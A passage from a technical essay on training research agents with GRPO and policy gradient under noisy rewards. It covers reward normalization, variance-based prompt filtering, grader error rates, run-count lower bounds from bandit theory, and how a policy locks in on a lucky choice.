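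This effect is strongest in groups of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the group's standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The better-scoring run gets +1 and the other −1, whether their losses differ by 0.3 or by 0.00001.

Dividing by the spread of rewards within a group cannot change that group's signal-to-noise ratio, because it rescales signal and noise by the same factor. If every update uses the same prompt and the spread stays constant, the division only rescales the learning rate. Wei and colleagues also note that popular optimizers such as AdamW already make step size largely independent of gradient size. The division matters when the spread differs between groups, because it changes how much weight each group gets.

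This can happen when the agent stops writing broken code. On Si and colleagues' reward scale, working code earns about 0.305 and a crash earns zero. If one proposal in a group of eight crashes, the group's standard deviation is about 0.10. The crashed proposal gets an advantage of −2.6, the others get about +0.4, and seed noise shifts these values by only about 0.01. Once all eight proposals work, the standard deviation is roughly the seed noise, about 0.0009. The same small differences between working proposals now produce advantages about 100 times as large. The update is as large as before, but it now favours whichever proposals got lucky seeds instead of teaching the agent to avoid crashes.

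The spread can also differ between research tasks. Suppose an agent trains on two codebases, one untuned and one highly tuned. In the untuned one, the proposals' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.03 and the seed noise has one of 0.01. In the tuned one, the standard deviations are 0.0003 for true effects and 0.001 for seed noise. True effects then account for 90% of the reward variance in the untuned task and 8% in the tuned one, but the division gives both tasks equal weight. Without it, advantages from the tuned task would be about 30 times smaller and would hardly disturb the update.

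Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive this effect in a general form in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They model each reward as a true value f plus noise with variance τ². The variance of the rewards in a group is then approximately Var(f) + τ², and dividing by its square root gives every prompt the same total variance. When τ² is large compared with Var(f), nearly all of that variance is noise. They conclude that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when rewards are noisy and close together.

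To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with eight responses per prompt scored by a reward model (a network that rates responses). They tried three versions of the reward: quality alone, quality multiplied by a measure of unusual wording, and quality multiplied by a measure of different meaning. The first two benchmarks below are win rates in per cent, judged by GPT-4o. The third counts the different answers the model gives to the same prompt.

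| Reward | AlpacaEval, with / without division | Arena-Hard creative writing, with / without | Distinct answers, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7 / 52.6 | 61.1 / 68.1 | 2.08 / 2.28 |
| Quality × unusual wording | 48.5 / 53.8 | 65.3 / 71.9 | 2.79 / 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6 / 55.2 | 69.7 / 68.8 | 3.35 / 5.49 |

Removing the division improved eight of the nine results. The ninth, on Arena-Hard, fell by 0.9 points, well within that benchmark's margin of three to four points. I would not put much weight on the size of any one gain, because the comparison seems to use only one trained model per setting. The experiment also did not vary the amount of noise, so it supports the explanation only indirectly. A reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so its errors, unlike seed noise, are not redrawn on each run.

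In mathematics, where the reward was whether the final answer was correct, the division made almost no difference. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 23.4% with it and 23.5% without it on four competition benchmarks. When such a reward has no random error, a group of equally good answers gets identical rewards and produces no update, so there is no noise to enlarge. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* calculates that 44% of groups of eight would have identical rewards on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems. Some methods discard these groups to save computation. This filter would almost never remove a group scored by validation loss, because two runs with different seeds practically never have the same loss.

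Keeping the division can also restrain noise. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explains that the division shrinks the advantages from prompts with widely varying rewards, which can make training more stable. This helps when those rewards vary widely because of noise. Section 2's speedrun and Mac mini experiments have seed noise of 0.0014 and 0.038 in their respective units, and without rescaling the Mac mini would dominate a shared update for no good reason. So the division helps if tasks differ mainly in their units or noise levels, and hurts if they differ mainly in how much the agent's choices affect the reward.

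Two other papers support keeping the division under certain conditions. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that it can speed up convergence by taking larger steps on prompts where the objective is smoother, provided that updates for different prompts do not interfere too much. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Averaged over five runs, the model used the correct format 76% of the time with the division and 0% without it, with similar accuracy (30.2% and 29.3%). Removing the division could cause the same problem for an agent rewarded for both valid code and a low loss.

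### Filtering prompts by reward variance

*RAGEN-2* instead drops the prompts that seem to carry little signal. It sorted prompts into six groups by the variance of their rewards and measured the gradients. The part of the gradient from rewards grew with the variance, while the part from regularizers, which keep the policy random or close to its starting point, was the same in all six groups. When rewards barely varied, the regularizers therefore dominated the update, and the model drifted towards reasoning that looked varied but hardly depended on the prompt.

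The filter samples several attempts at each prompt and ranks the prompts by reward variance. It keeps the highest-ranked prompts that together account for a set share of the total variance, usually 90%, and updates only on those. The main experiments used a three-billion-parameter Qwen model and 128 attempts per update. With PPO, an older policy-gradient method, filtering raised the peak success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on the navigation game FrozenLake. It made no difference on an arithmetic game that the model already solved 98% of the time. With GRPO, filtering raised the peak on Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1% but lowered it on FrozenLake from 70.9% to 67.9%.

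In a more direct test, four Sokoban runs each trained on a different quarter of the prompts, ranked by reward variance. The runs on the two higher-variance quarters reached success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, and the other two reached 10.7% and 11.0%. Filtering also cut the time per update by 26% to 41%, because fewer attempts entered the gradient calculation. However, every attempt still had to be run, which for a research agent uses most of the resources.

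Reward variance is a much less reliable guide when the reward itself is noisy. *RAGEN-2* proves that the signal-to-noise ratio of an update from G attempts is at most

√G · √(reward variance) / σ,

where the reward variance includes the noise. In the running example the reward variance is 1.01σ², so with eight runs this upper limit is 2.8. The actual ratio is 0.28. Only the variance of the true averages, Δ²p(1 − p), contributes to the signal, and putting that in place of the reward variance gives d√(N·p(1 − p)) again.

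The paper also gives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's normalized update. The bound is proportional to σ² divided by the reward variance. Since the reward variance includes the seed-noise variance σ², this ratio cannot exceed 1. It is 0.99 in the running example, so the bound is within 1% of its maximum.

When noise was added to FrozenLake by making moves more random, the filter clearly helped at 0% to 50% randomness, but its advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%. The filter also helped more when reward variance differed strongly between prompts. In the GRPO experiment on FrozenLake where filtering lowered performance by five points, the standard deviation of the reward variance across prompts was only a third of its mean. In two Sokoban experiments where filtering helped, this standard deviation was larger than the mean.

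A research agent that filtered tasks in this way could favor those with the noisiest experiments. Rerunning one proposal with several seeds would give an estimate of σ², which the agent could subtract from the reward variance. This should work for large effects, because at d = 2 and p = 0.5 the true difference doubles the reward variance. At d = 0.2 it adds only 1%, and measuring a variance to within 1% takes about 20,000 runs. With a single fixed prompt, as in Si and colleagues' experiments, there are no other tasks to choose from.

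### One score for thousands of tokens

Standard GRPO gives every token of a proposal the same advantage, so when a lucky seed raises the reward, the update reinforces more than the research choice. If the proposal was to change the learning-rate schedule, the update makes that schedule more likely, along with the model's opening phrase, its discussion of the alternatives it rejected, and its variable names.

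Only some of these tokens affect the experiment, but the noise in its result enters the gradient of every token. The gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated on average, so the variance of their sum grows in proportion to their number. For rewards between 0 and 1, Wei and colleagues prove that the noise scale grows at most linearly with the number of tokens, as long as the true gradient does not shrink. A response ten times as long may then need a batch up to ten times as large for an equally accurate update.

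Suppose the tokens that state the research choice account for 1% of the noise variance in the gradient, and the rest of the text has no effect on the score. The noise scale of the whole update is then 10,000 runs instead of 100. With a batch of 128, the expected cosine is about 0.11, so the update is nearly at right angles to the true gradient. The part that concerns the research choice still points the right way 87% of the time. Whether the rest of the update does any damage depends on how much its effects spread through shared parameters, which the two-choice model doesn't capture.

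Gradients in GRPO are noisy even when the reward has no seed noise. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and found a consistently lower gradient signal-to-noise ratio with GRPO than with supervised fine-tuning, where every token has its own target. They attribute this to the single reward per response and to GRPO's clipping and normalization, but do not report how much each contributes.

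The choice of optimizer can amplify this noise. Muon, which has worked well in pretraining, gives all directions in a weight matrix's update about the same strength, including those that contain mostly noise. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose steadily with AdamW but collapsed to nearly zero with Muon. A version of Muon that suppresses the weaker directions did better than AdamW.

PPO can avoid giving every token the full noisy score by training a second network, the *critic*, to predict the final reward from the text so far. The advantage of an early token can then depend mostly on how the prediction changes soon afterwards, and only slightly on the final score. In one of Wei and colleagues' settings, the final score has a weight of about 0.14 in the advantage of the first token of a long response. Since the critic learns from many runs, it could in principle average out some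 of their seed noise, but its errors also bias the advantages.

Their experiments suggest that a critic is worthwhile mainly when batches are small. For a three-billion-parameter model learning mathematics, GRPO caught up with PPO at batches of 256 to 1,024 responses, depending on how heavily PPO relied on its critic. For agents working in a computer terminal over up to 64 turns, GRPO caught up only at 2,048, the largest batch tested, with one training run per setting. Research agents train on batches well below that, which is a reason to try a critic. But the critics in these experiments were given information hidden from the policy, such as a reference solution in the mathematics task, and an open research problem has no reference solution.

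## How many experiment runs learning needs

A policy can recover from a few updates in the wrong direction if enough later ones go in the right direction. The minimum number of runs this takes depends on the signal-to-noise ratio d and is the same for any training method. It applies equally to a language model trained with GRPO and a statistician analyzing the results, because both have only the scores to learn from.

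### The evidence in one run

Suppose a research choice has an average validation loss of either 3.280 or 3.278, and one run returns a score. The evidence from that run is the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the score is under the true average, divided by how probable it is under the false one. The unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by about 2.7. For two normal distributions with the same σ and averages Δ apart, the evidence from one run is on average

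Δ²/(2σ²) = d²/2.

In the running example this average is 0.02 nats, so a typical run multiplies the odds by only 1.02. The standard deviation of single runs is d = 0.2 nats, ten times the average, which is why so many runs favour the wrong hypothesis.

Evidence from independent runs adds up. Halving the gap Δ cuts the evidence per run to a quarter, so the same certainty takes four times as many runs. The number of runs therefore grows as σ²/Δ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

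Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, prove a general version that also covers learners that decide what to run next, and when to stop, from the results so far. It compares two possible worlds in which different choices are best. A learner that errs with probability at most δ in both worlds must collect, on average, at least

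kl(δ, 1−δ) = (1 − 2δ) · log((1−δ)/δ)

nats of evidence between them. At 5% error this is 2.65 nats. At 0.02 nats per run, that would take about 130 runs.

### Bounds for two choices

Those 130 runs are enough only if the learner already knows the size of the gap and needs to find out which choice is ahead. If the size is unknown too, the learner must also rule out worlds in which the worse choice is very slightly better. The hardest of these to rule out puts both averages near the midpoint, so that each differs from its real value by only Δ/2. One run then carries a quarter as much evidence, 0.005 nats. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, state the resulting bound on the expected total for both choices:

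runs ≥ (8σ²/Δ²) · kl(δ, 1−δ).

In the running example, this gives 200 × 2.65 = 530 runs, or 265 for each choice. A 25-minute run on eight GPUs uses 3.3 GPU-hours, so one comparison takes about 1,770 GPU-hours. That is as much compute as four of Si and colleagues' updates, and it would take nine days on a single eight-GPU machine.

| d | Runs at 5% error | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 71 |
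| 0.5 | 85 | 283 |
| 0.2 | 530 | 1,770 |
| 0.1 | 2,120 | 7,070 |
| 0.05 | 8,480 | 28,300 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed, while lowering the error rate from 5% to 1% multiplies it by only 1.7. By this bound, ranking the May 2026 speedrun record and its predecessor by final loss, at a d of about 0.5, would take about 85 runs, roughly four times the 20 made for the record.

The figure of 530 runs is a lower bound, and the best methods with proven guarantees need more. One simple rule alternates between the two choices and stops once the summed difference in scores is large enough. It matches the bound when δ is extremely small. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that one version of this rule stays within its allowed error rate. With that rate set at 5%, this version would stop after roughly 1,900 runs in the running example.

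But the bound also requires at most 5% error however small the gap turns out to be, which is stricter than some researchers need. Someone who cares only about gaps of 0.002 or more can fix the number of runs in advance and needs only about 270 in total (900 GPU-hours). All of these figures still grow as σ²/Δ².

A learning agent also pays for its bad picks along the way. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that any learner that does well on every bandit problem must, over a long series of n runs, pick the worse of two options at least about

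(2σ²/Δ²) · log n

times. The regret is Δ times this number, or (2σ²/Δ) · log n. The better choice eventually gets nearly all the runs, so its average is soon well known. Only runs of the worse choice show whether it might really be the better one, and each of them carries 0.02 nats. The factor log n appears because a longer series makes a permanent mistake more costly, so the learner has to be surer.

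For n = 1,000, the formula gives about 345 picks of the worse choice and a regret of 0.69, compared with 1.0 for picking at random. For n = 10,000, it gives 460 picks and a regret of 0.92, compared with 10 for picking at random. These figures are rough because the theorem describes the limit of very long series. Policy gradient usually has higher regret than the bound because it can settle on a choice too early.

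### Many choices with unequal gaps

With more than two choices, the close competitors account for most of the cost. Let Δₐ be the gap between choice a and the best one, and give the best choice the gap to its runner-up. Garivier and Kaufmann show that the minimum number of runs lies between

kl(δ, 1−δ) · Σ 2σ²/Δₐ²

and twice that amount, with the sum taken over all choices.

Suppose an agent has ten ideas. One is 0.002 behind the best, and the other eight are 0.01 behind, which gives those eight d = 1. The minimum number of runs is then between 530 and 615. The eight clearly worse ideas add at most 16% to the number of runs needed to separate the top two.

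If all nine are only 0.002 behind, the minimum rises to 2,120 runs, or about 7,070 GPU-hours. The best allocation is 530 runs for the leading idea and about 177 for each of the others. Si and colleagues ran each idea once, and one of their batches had 128 ideas. If 127 of those were 0.002 behind the best, it would take about 20,000 runs to identify the winner.

An agent rarely needs the single best idea, though. If it accepts any idea within some tolerance of the best, gaps smaller than the tolerance no longer increase the number of runs needed. Kaufmann and colleagues give a bound for pass/fail rewards in which the tolerance replaces these smaller gaps. An agent that accepts a loss up to 0.01 above the best needs about 1/25 as many runs as one that must resolve differences of 0.002.

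### Pass/fail rewards with errors

Most experiments on noisy rewards use tasks where an answer is right or wrong and the grader sometimes makes a mistake. The *true-positive rate* is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that it passes. The difference between them is

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

A perfect grader has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. If the grader flips each verdict with probability 10%, J is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

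If a policy's answers are correct with probability s, its average reward is the false-positive rate plus J·s, where J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The gap in average reward between two choices is therefore multiplied by J. A pass/fail reward with average q has variance q(1 − q), which changes little while q stays near one half. The number of runs needed depends on the variance divided by the squared gap, so it grows roughly as 1/J². Flipping 10% of verdicts multiplies the runs by about 1.6, and flipping 40% multiplies them by 25.

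Grading errors add more runs when correct answers are rare. If 1% of answers are correct, a perfect grader gives rewards with a variance of about 0.01. If the grader flips 10% of its verdicts, the variance rises to about 0.10, because most passes are now mistakes. With this higher variance and a smaller gap between the average rewards for correct and incorrect answers, learning needs about 15 times as many runs.

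The same measure applies to seed noise. If an agent runs two choices once each at d = 0.2 and records only which one scored better, it is right 56% of the time, so J is about 0.11 and 1/J² is about 80. A grader that flips 44% of its verdicts has about the same J. Recording only the winner discards the size of the difference, as GRPO does in groups of two. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 420 runs by majority vote, compared with 270 if the agent averages the scores.

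### What J predicts for training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether grading errors only slow learning down or also change where it ends. They follow the probability p of a wrong answer under GRPO. In the limit of small steps and no sampling error,

dp/dt = −η · (J/s) · [p(1 − p)]²,

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, however small J is. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. Noise would then affect the speed of learning but not the final accuracy.

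In this theory the training time grows roughly as 1/J, rather than the 1/J² above, because the theory leaves out sampling error. After T updates, the accumulated signal is proportional to J·T and the accumulated random error to √T. Their ratio is J√T, so the number of updates needed for a given reliability grows as 1/J². The 1/J scaling applies only if each update averages so many samples that its random error hardly matters. At d = 0.2, 8 or even 128 experiments per update are far too few for that.

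To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 updates, with eight answers per problem and five runs per setting. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. Training with perfect grading raised this to 20.8%, and training at J = 0.7 raised it to 18.6%. At J = 0 accuracy reached only 13.4%, and at J = −0.1 it fell to 0.16%. These results support J = 0 as the boundary between learning and unlearning. The paper leaves open whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the perfectly graded ones.

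At J = 0.3, accuracy depended on the type of grading error. It was 16.0% when the grader's only errors were failing correct answers and 14.6% when its only errors were passing wrong ones. This is because, at a success rate of 13%, the reward variance is about 0.04 in the first case and 0.19 in the second, so the second needs about five times as many samples for the same reliability. The theory predicts the opposite order late in training, when most answers are correct.

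### Accuracy after training with flipped rewards

*Noise-corrected GRPO* flipped rewards on school-level word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH), using a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows its uncorrected results alongside those of Rad and colleagues, all as percentages of problems solved.

| Source | Model and task | No errors | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.1 |
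|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 20.8 | 18.6 | 14.6–16.0 | – |
| *Noise-corrected GRPO* | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 62.2 | 48.4 |
| *Noise-corrected GRPO* | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 50.2 | 35.0 |
| *Noise-corrected GRPO* | Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 24.9 | – |
| *Noise-corrected GRPO* | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 | – |

The two MATH rows are hard to reconcile with any rule based on J alone. At J = 0.3 the Qwen model lost more than half its accuracy and the Llama model lost almost none. The paper gives no spread across seeds for these figures, so seed noise could explain part of the 27-point difference, but probably not all of it.

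Other results vary just as much. In an experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on 500 MATH problems after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another set of experiments, flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those experiments left out clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one update can move the policy. Restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test. In *VIMPO* (2026), 25% flips hurt both of the training methods compared, but one consistently less than the other.

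*Noise-corrected GRPO* also tries to correct for reward noise. It estimates both error rates, subtracts the false-positive rate from each reward and divides the result by J. On GSM8K at J = 0.3, this raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 62.2% to 68.3%. The method uses the same two error rates for every response, so subtracting the group mean leaves only the original advantage divided by J. This scales signal and noise equally, so the gain cannot have come from recovering lost information.

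The correction therefore mostly increases the reward's weight relative to the other terms in the update. This may also explain why Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with corrected rewards at J = 0.7 but only 65.7% with perfect ones. The reward's weight may have been too small in the run with perfect rewards.

A research agent could hardly estimate J in any case, because the paper's guarantee requires a number of labelled examples that also grows as 1/J². At J = 0.11, estimating J to within 10% would take about 69,000 examples of each kind with known true answers.

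### Slower learning or lasting damage

Much of the disagreement comes from terms in the training objective that the simplest theory leaves out. Many set-ups add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Grading errors weaken the reward's effect by a factor of J but leave the penalty at full strength, so reward and penalty balance closer to the starting model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that the final accuracy is then strictly lower, however long training lasts. Rad and colleagues find the same balance point when they add the penalty to their equation, but they switched the penalty off in their experiments.

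*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation makes up for grading errors. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K and varied the number of answers per problem. The accuracy gap caused by grading errors persisted even with much more computation. This is evidence that extra sampling doesn't always repair the damage. It is weaker evidence about the final accuracy, because more answers per problem reduce the random error of an update but leave its average shrunk by the factor J. More updates might close the gap.

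The pattern of errors within a group matters too. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with a reward equal to the share of unit tests passed. In one condition, they sometimes flipped all the results for a group of answers. Flip rates up to 20% lowered performance by less than one percentage point and 30% lowered it by about two, while 40% lowered it substantially. The 95% interval at 20% includes losses of up to 2.9 points, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result.

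Flipping individual answers lowered the final score more than flipping whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the score was 0.863 with individual flips, 0.883 with whole-group flips and 0.884 without errors. Flipping individual unit tests gave 0.852. These comparisons rest on two to six runs each.

GRPO's normalization probably explains much of this. If all eight answers in a group are correct, their rewards are equal and cause no update. Flipping all eight rewards leaves them equal, so there is still no update. Flipping only one gives that answer an advantage of −2.6, even though it is as good as the others. At a 10% flip rate, 57% of all-correct groups contain at least one flipped reward. Seed noise also changes rewards individually, so it has a similar effect.

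Reward errors harm learning most when they stay the same each time the model is trained on a problem. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a dataset that earlier work had described as entirely mislabelled, and found that at least 16% of its answers were correct. They removed those and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. Accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with correct labels, and no better than with a reward that only checked the answer's format.

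Ordinary human labeling mistakes did similar damage. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 training examples for writing database queries. Across five models, training on the original labels instead of the corrected ones lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

More sampling doesn't help when a problem has a fixed wrong label, because one particular wrong answer earns the reward every time and the correct answer never does. J is then effectively negative for that problem, even if the average over all problems is positive. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* adds that a label can influence training only if the model sometimes produces an answer that matches it. The wrong labels in the mathematics experiment were answers the same model had generated, so it matched them easily, and its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels.

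This also helps explain why results on corrections conflict. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, found that two corrections for unreliable graders improved on uncorrected training, and that one of them stayed stable under heavy noise. Zhu and Kang tested the stable correction on fixed wrong labels and gave it the true error rates, but it brought no consistent improvement. The errors in their labels depended on the question, which violates the correction's assumption that they are independent of it.

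Seed noise is one of the errors that slow learning, as long as every repeat uses a new seed. An agent can accidentally break this condition by storing each experiment's score and training on it many times. A lucky result then keeps its inflated reward, which acts like a fixed wrong label. Reusing stored scores saves GPU-hours but adds no new evidence about those experiments.

### Pooling evidence across tasks

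These bounds treat each comparison as a separate problem, so they may look too pessimistic for a language model, which can apply what it learned on one codebase to the next.

Learning from many codebases together can greatly reduce the runs needed on each. Suppose the agent works on 100 codebases with the same seed noise, and a certain change lowers the loss by 0.002 in all of them. Every run then gives evidence about the same effect, so the bound of 530 runs applies to all the codebases combined, rather than to each one. Each codebase needs only about five runs, or 18 GPU-hours instead of 1,770.

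An agent can also pool evidence across similar proposals within one task. If the 128 ideas in a batch belong to ten families and all members of a family have the same effect, finding the best family takes about 2,120 runs, down from about 20,000, again with gaps of 0.002. Si and colleagues trained on a single prompt per task, so this was the main way their agent could pool evidence.

Knowing how large effects usually are saves fewer runs. If the agent knows the size of the gap in advance and must find only its direction, it needs a quarter of the runs, about 130 instead of 530. Lattimore points out that the Lai and Robbins bound does not apply in this case either, and that the best possible regret is a quarter as large. General knowledge from pretraining can also help. A model that starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the better choice needs 0.75 nats of evidence to reach 19 to 1, compared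 with 2.94 if it starts from even odds and 5.1 if it starts at 9 to 1 in favour of the worse choice.

All of this assumes that effects carry over from one codebase to another. Suppose the change helps by 0.002 on average, but its effect varies between codebases with a standard deviation of 0.002. Pooling still shows whether the change helps on average, and needs almost the same number of runs, because this variation is small compared with the seed noise. But the change is harmful in about 16% of codebases, and a policy that relies only on the average will choose wrongly in all of them, however many runs it makes elsewhere. To recognize an exception, the agent needs evidence from that codebase. About 100 runs there, 50 of each choice, would count as much as the pooled average in estimating the local effect.

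Effects in machine learning vary this much at least sometimes. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, HybridNorm helped at 1.2 billion parameters but made training diverge at 3 billion. An agent that had pooled results across model sizes would have recommended HybridNorm.

The objection is therefore right that the number of runs per task can fall a hundredfold when many tasks share the same answer. But the total number of runs still depends on σ²/Δ². If the shared gap is 0.001 instead of 0.002, the 100 codebases together need 2,120 runs. Runs on other codebases also can't show where a particular codebase is an exception.

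## How a policy locks in on a lucky choice

A learner can get near the minimum run counts in Section 4 only if it keeps testing the choices it is unsure about, and policy gradient has no rule that makes it do this. The policy determines which experiments the agent runs next, so a lucky score also changes the evidence the agent collects later. This can end in *lock-in*, where the policy gives nearly all its probability to one choice and rarely samples the alternatives.

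### From one lucky score to lock-in

Suppose an agent has two choices, A and B, and A is slightly better. Each has an adjustable preference, as in Section 1, and both start at a probability of 50%. Rewards are in units of seed noise, so σ = 1 and the gap between A and B is d. The agent updates after every run with a learning rate of η = 1, which is large but makes the steps easy to see.

The agent runs B, which by luck scores two standard deviations above the baseline. B's preference rises by 1 and A's falls by 1, which raises B's probability to 88%. If B then scores two standard deviations below the baseline, its probability falls only to 82%. The update for a sampled choice is proportional to one minus its probability, so the bad score reverses only about a quarter of the preference change from the good score. A run of A would have a much larger effect, but after the lucky score only 12%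 of runs go to A.

On average, each run moves the difference between the two preferences towards A by 2ηd·p(1 − p), where p is A's probability. This correction is 25 times slower at p = 1% than at 50%, and 250 times slower at 0.1%. With d = 0.2, a lower η = 0.1, and noise ignored, A needs about 330 runs to climb back to 50% from 10%, 2,700 from 1%, and 25,300 from 0.1%. At 3.3 GPU-hours per run, the recovery from 1% takes about 9,000 GPU-hours, five times the minimum needed to tell the two choices apart.

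These figures assume one run per update. An update that averages N runs behaves roughly like N single-run updates with a learning rate of η/N, so larger batches slow the whole process, including any lock-in on a wrong choice.

A statistician with the same scores could average them separately for A and B and see how weak the evidence is. Policy gradient can't do this because it stores only the preferences. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* that its decisions depend on the order in which the rewards arrived, so they can't be determined from a simple summary such as each choice's average score.

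### Two equally good choices

If A and B are equally good, the updates average zero, so the difference between the preferences follows a random walk with no drift. Its steps have a standard deviation of 2η√(p(1 − p)), which is η when p is 50%, a fifth of that at 99% and a sixteenth at 99.9%. The walk therefore moves quickly when p is near 50% and slowly when p is near 0 or 100%, so the policy spends most of its time strongly favoring one choice.

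Lattimore's diffusion analysis treats these steps as continuous motion, which makes the times easy to calculate. On average, one of the two choices reaches 90% probability after about 6/η² runs and 99% after about 59/η², or 600 and 5,900 runs at η = 0.1. From 99%, the policy has a two-in-three chance of reaching 99.9% before it returns to 50%. It will eventually return to 50%, but the average wait is infinite.

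Locking in on one of two equally good choices doesn't lower the policy's score, but it makes the policy's probabilities poor evidence of which choice is better. A policy can put 99% probability on a choice that is better than the alternative, equal to it or slightly worse. A researcher who treated that probability as a finding about optimizers or architectures could easily report a preference that arose by chance.

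### The hot stove effect

Bad luck can remove a good choice in the same way. Denrell and March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. A learner that repeats what has worked stops trying a good choice after an unlucky score, so it never corrects its low estimate. When a poor choice gets a lucky score, the learner tries it again and can discover the mistake.

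Baudry and colleagues use this effect to build a case where policy gradient does badly. Choice A gives a reward of 1 or −1 at random, with a small positive average Δ, and choice B always gives 0. They use no baseline, so choosing B leaves the policy unchanged, and A's probability can recover only if the policy chooses A again.

At η = 0.5, twelve consecutive scores of −1 reduce the probability of choosing A from 50% to about 1 in 42,000. The agent then has a 62% chance of not trying A in its next 20,000 runs. A longer sequence with about twelve more bad scores than good ones has a similar effect. Keeping A untried for ten times as many runs takes only two or three more bad scores, because each one cuts A's odds by a constant factor.

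New research ideas are especially vulnerable to this lock-in because they start with a low probability, and the first two or three scores can make them too unlikely to be sampled again.

### The learning-rate threshold for two choices

A smaller learning rate makes lock-in on the wrong choice less likely, because no short run of luck can then move the policy far. For two choices with rewards between −1 and 1, Baudry and colleagues prove that the critical learning rate is close to the gap Δ. A little below it, the regret after n runs is at most about

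log(1 + 4ηΔn) / (2η)

plus a constant, in every such problem. Above it, there are problems where regret grows at least roughly as n to the power 1 − Δ/η. At η = 2Δ this is √n, and at η = 5Δ it is n^0.8, not far from the linear growth of an agent that never learns.

For noise of standard deviation σ the threshold becomes about Δ/σ², or simply d when rewards are in units of seed noise. The diffusion approximation gives an intuitive reason for this value. The average movement of the preference difference is 2ηΔp(1 − p) per run and its variance is 4η²σ²p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) cancels in their ratio, and the chance that the worse choice reaches a probability q before the better one does is

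1 / (1 + [q/(1 − q)]^(Δ/(ησ²))).

At η = Δ/σ² this equals 1 − q. A policy that has just become 99% sure is then wrong 1% of the time, so its confidence matches the evidence. A higher learning rate makes the policy overconfident, and a lower one makes it underconfident.

Baudry and colleagues simulated the two-choice problem 10,000 times for each of four learning rates, with Δ = 0.1 and noise close to 1. They counted how many simulations had higher regret than picking at random would. The table shows their results beside the formula for q = 99%.

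| Learning rate | Worse choice reaches 99% first (calculated) | Worse than random after 5,000 runs | Worse than random after 20,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ/2 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| Δ | 1% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 2Δ | 9% | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| 5Δ | 29% | 19.9% | 15.5% |

The columns measure different things, so they should not agree exactly, but the simulations show the difference between slow learning and lock-in. Nearly all the failures at Δ/2 disappear with more runs, whereas at 5Δ, four times as many runs eliminate only about a fifth of the failures.

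Below the threshold, policy gradient works very well with two choices. In the running example with d = 0.2 and η = 0.1, Lattimore's version of the bound caps regret over 10,000 runs at 0.42 in units of loss. The Lai and Robbins formula gave 0.92 in Section 4, but it does not apply here because setting η to half the gap requires knowing the gap.

A research agent normally doesn't know the gap d. Baudry and colleagues show that a learning rate of η = √(log n / n) keeps regret over n runs on the order of √(n log n), whatever the gap. For 1,000 runs this gives η = 0.083, which is safe at d = 0.2 but above the threshold at d = 0.05. The regret bound still holds at d = 0.05, but only because a mistake of 0.05σ per run adds up to at most 50σ over 1,000 runs.

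### Why more choices need a much smaller learning rate

With two choices, the average update always favours the better one. This stops being true as soon as there is a third. Let π₁ and π₂ be the probabilities of the best and second-best choices, Δ the gap between them, and R the policy's current average shortfall from the best choice. Lattimore shows that the best choice's preference moves relative to the second-best's by an average of

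η · [π₂Δ + (π₁ − π₂)R]

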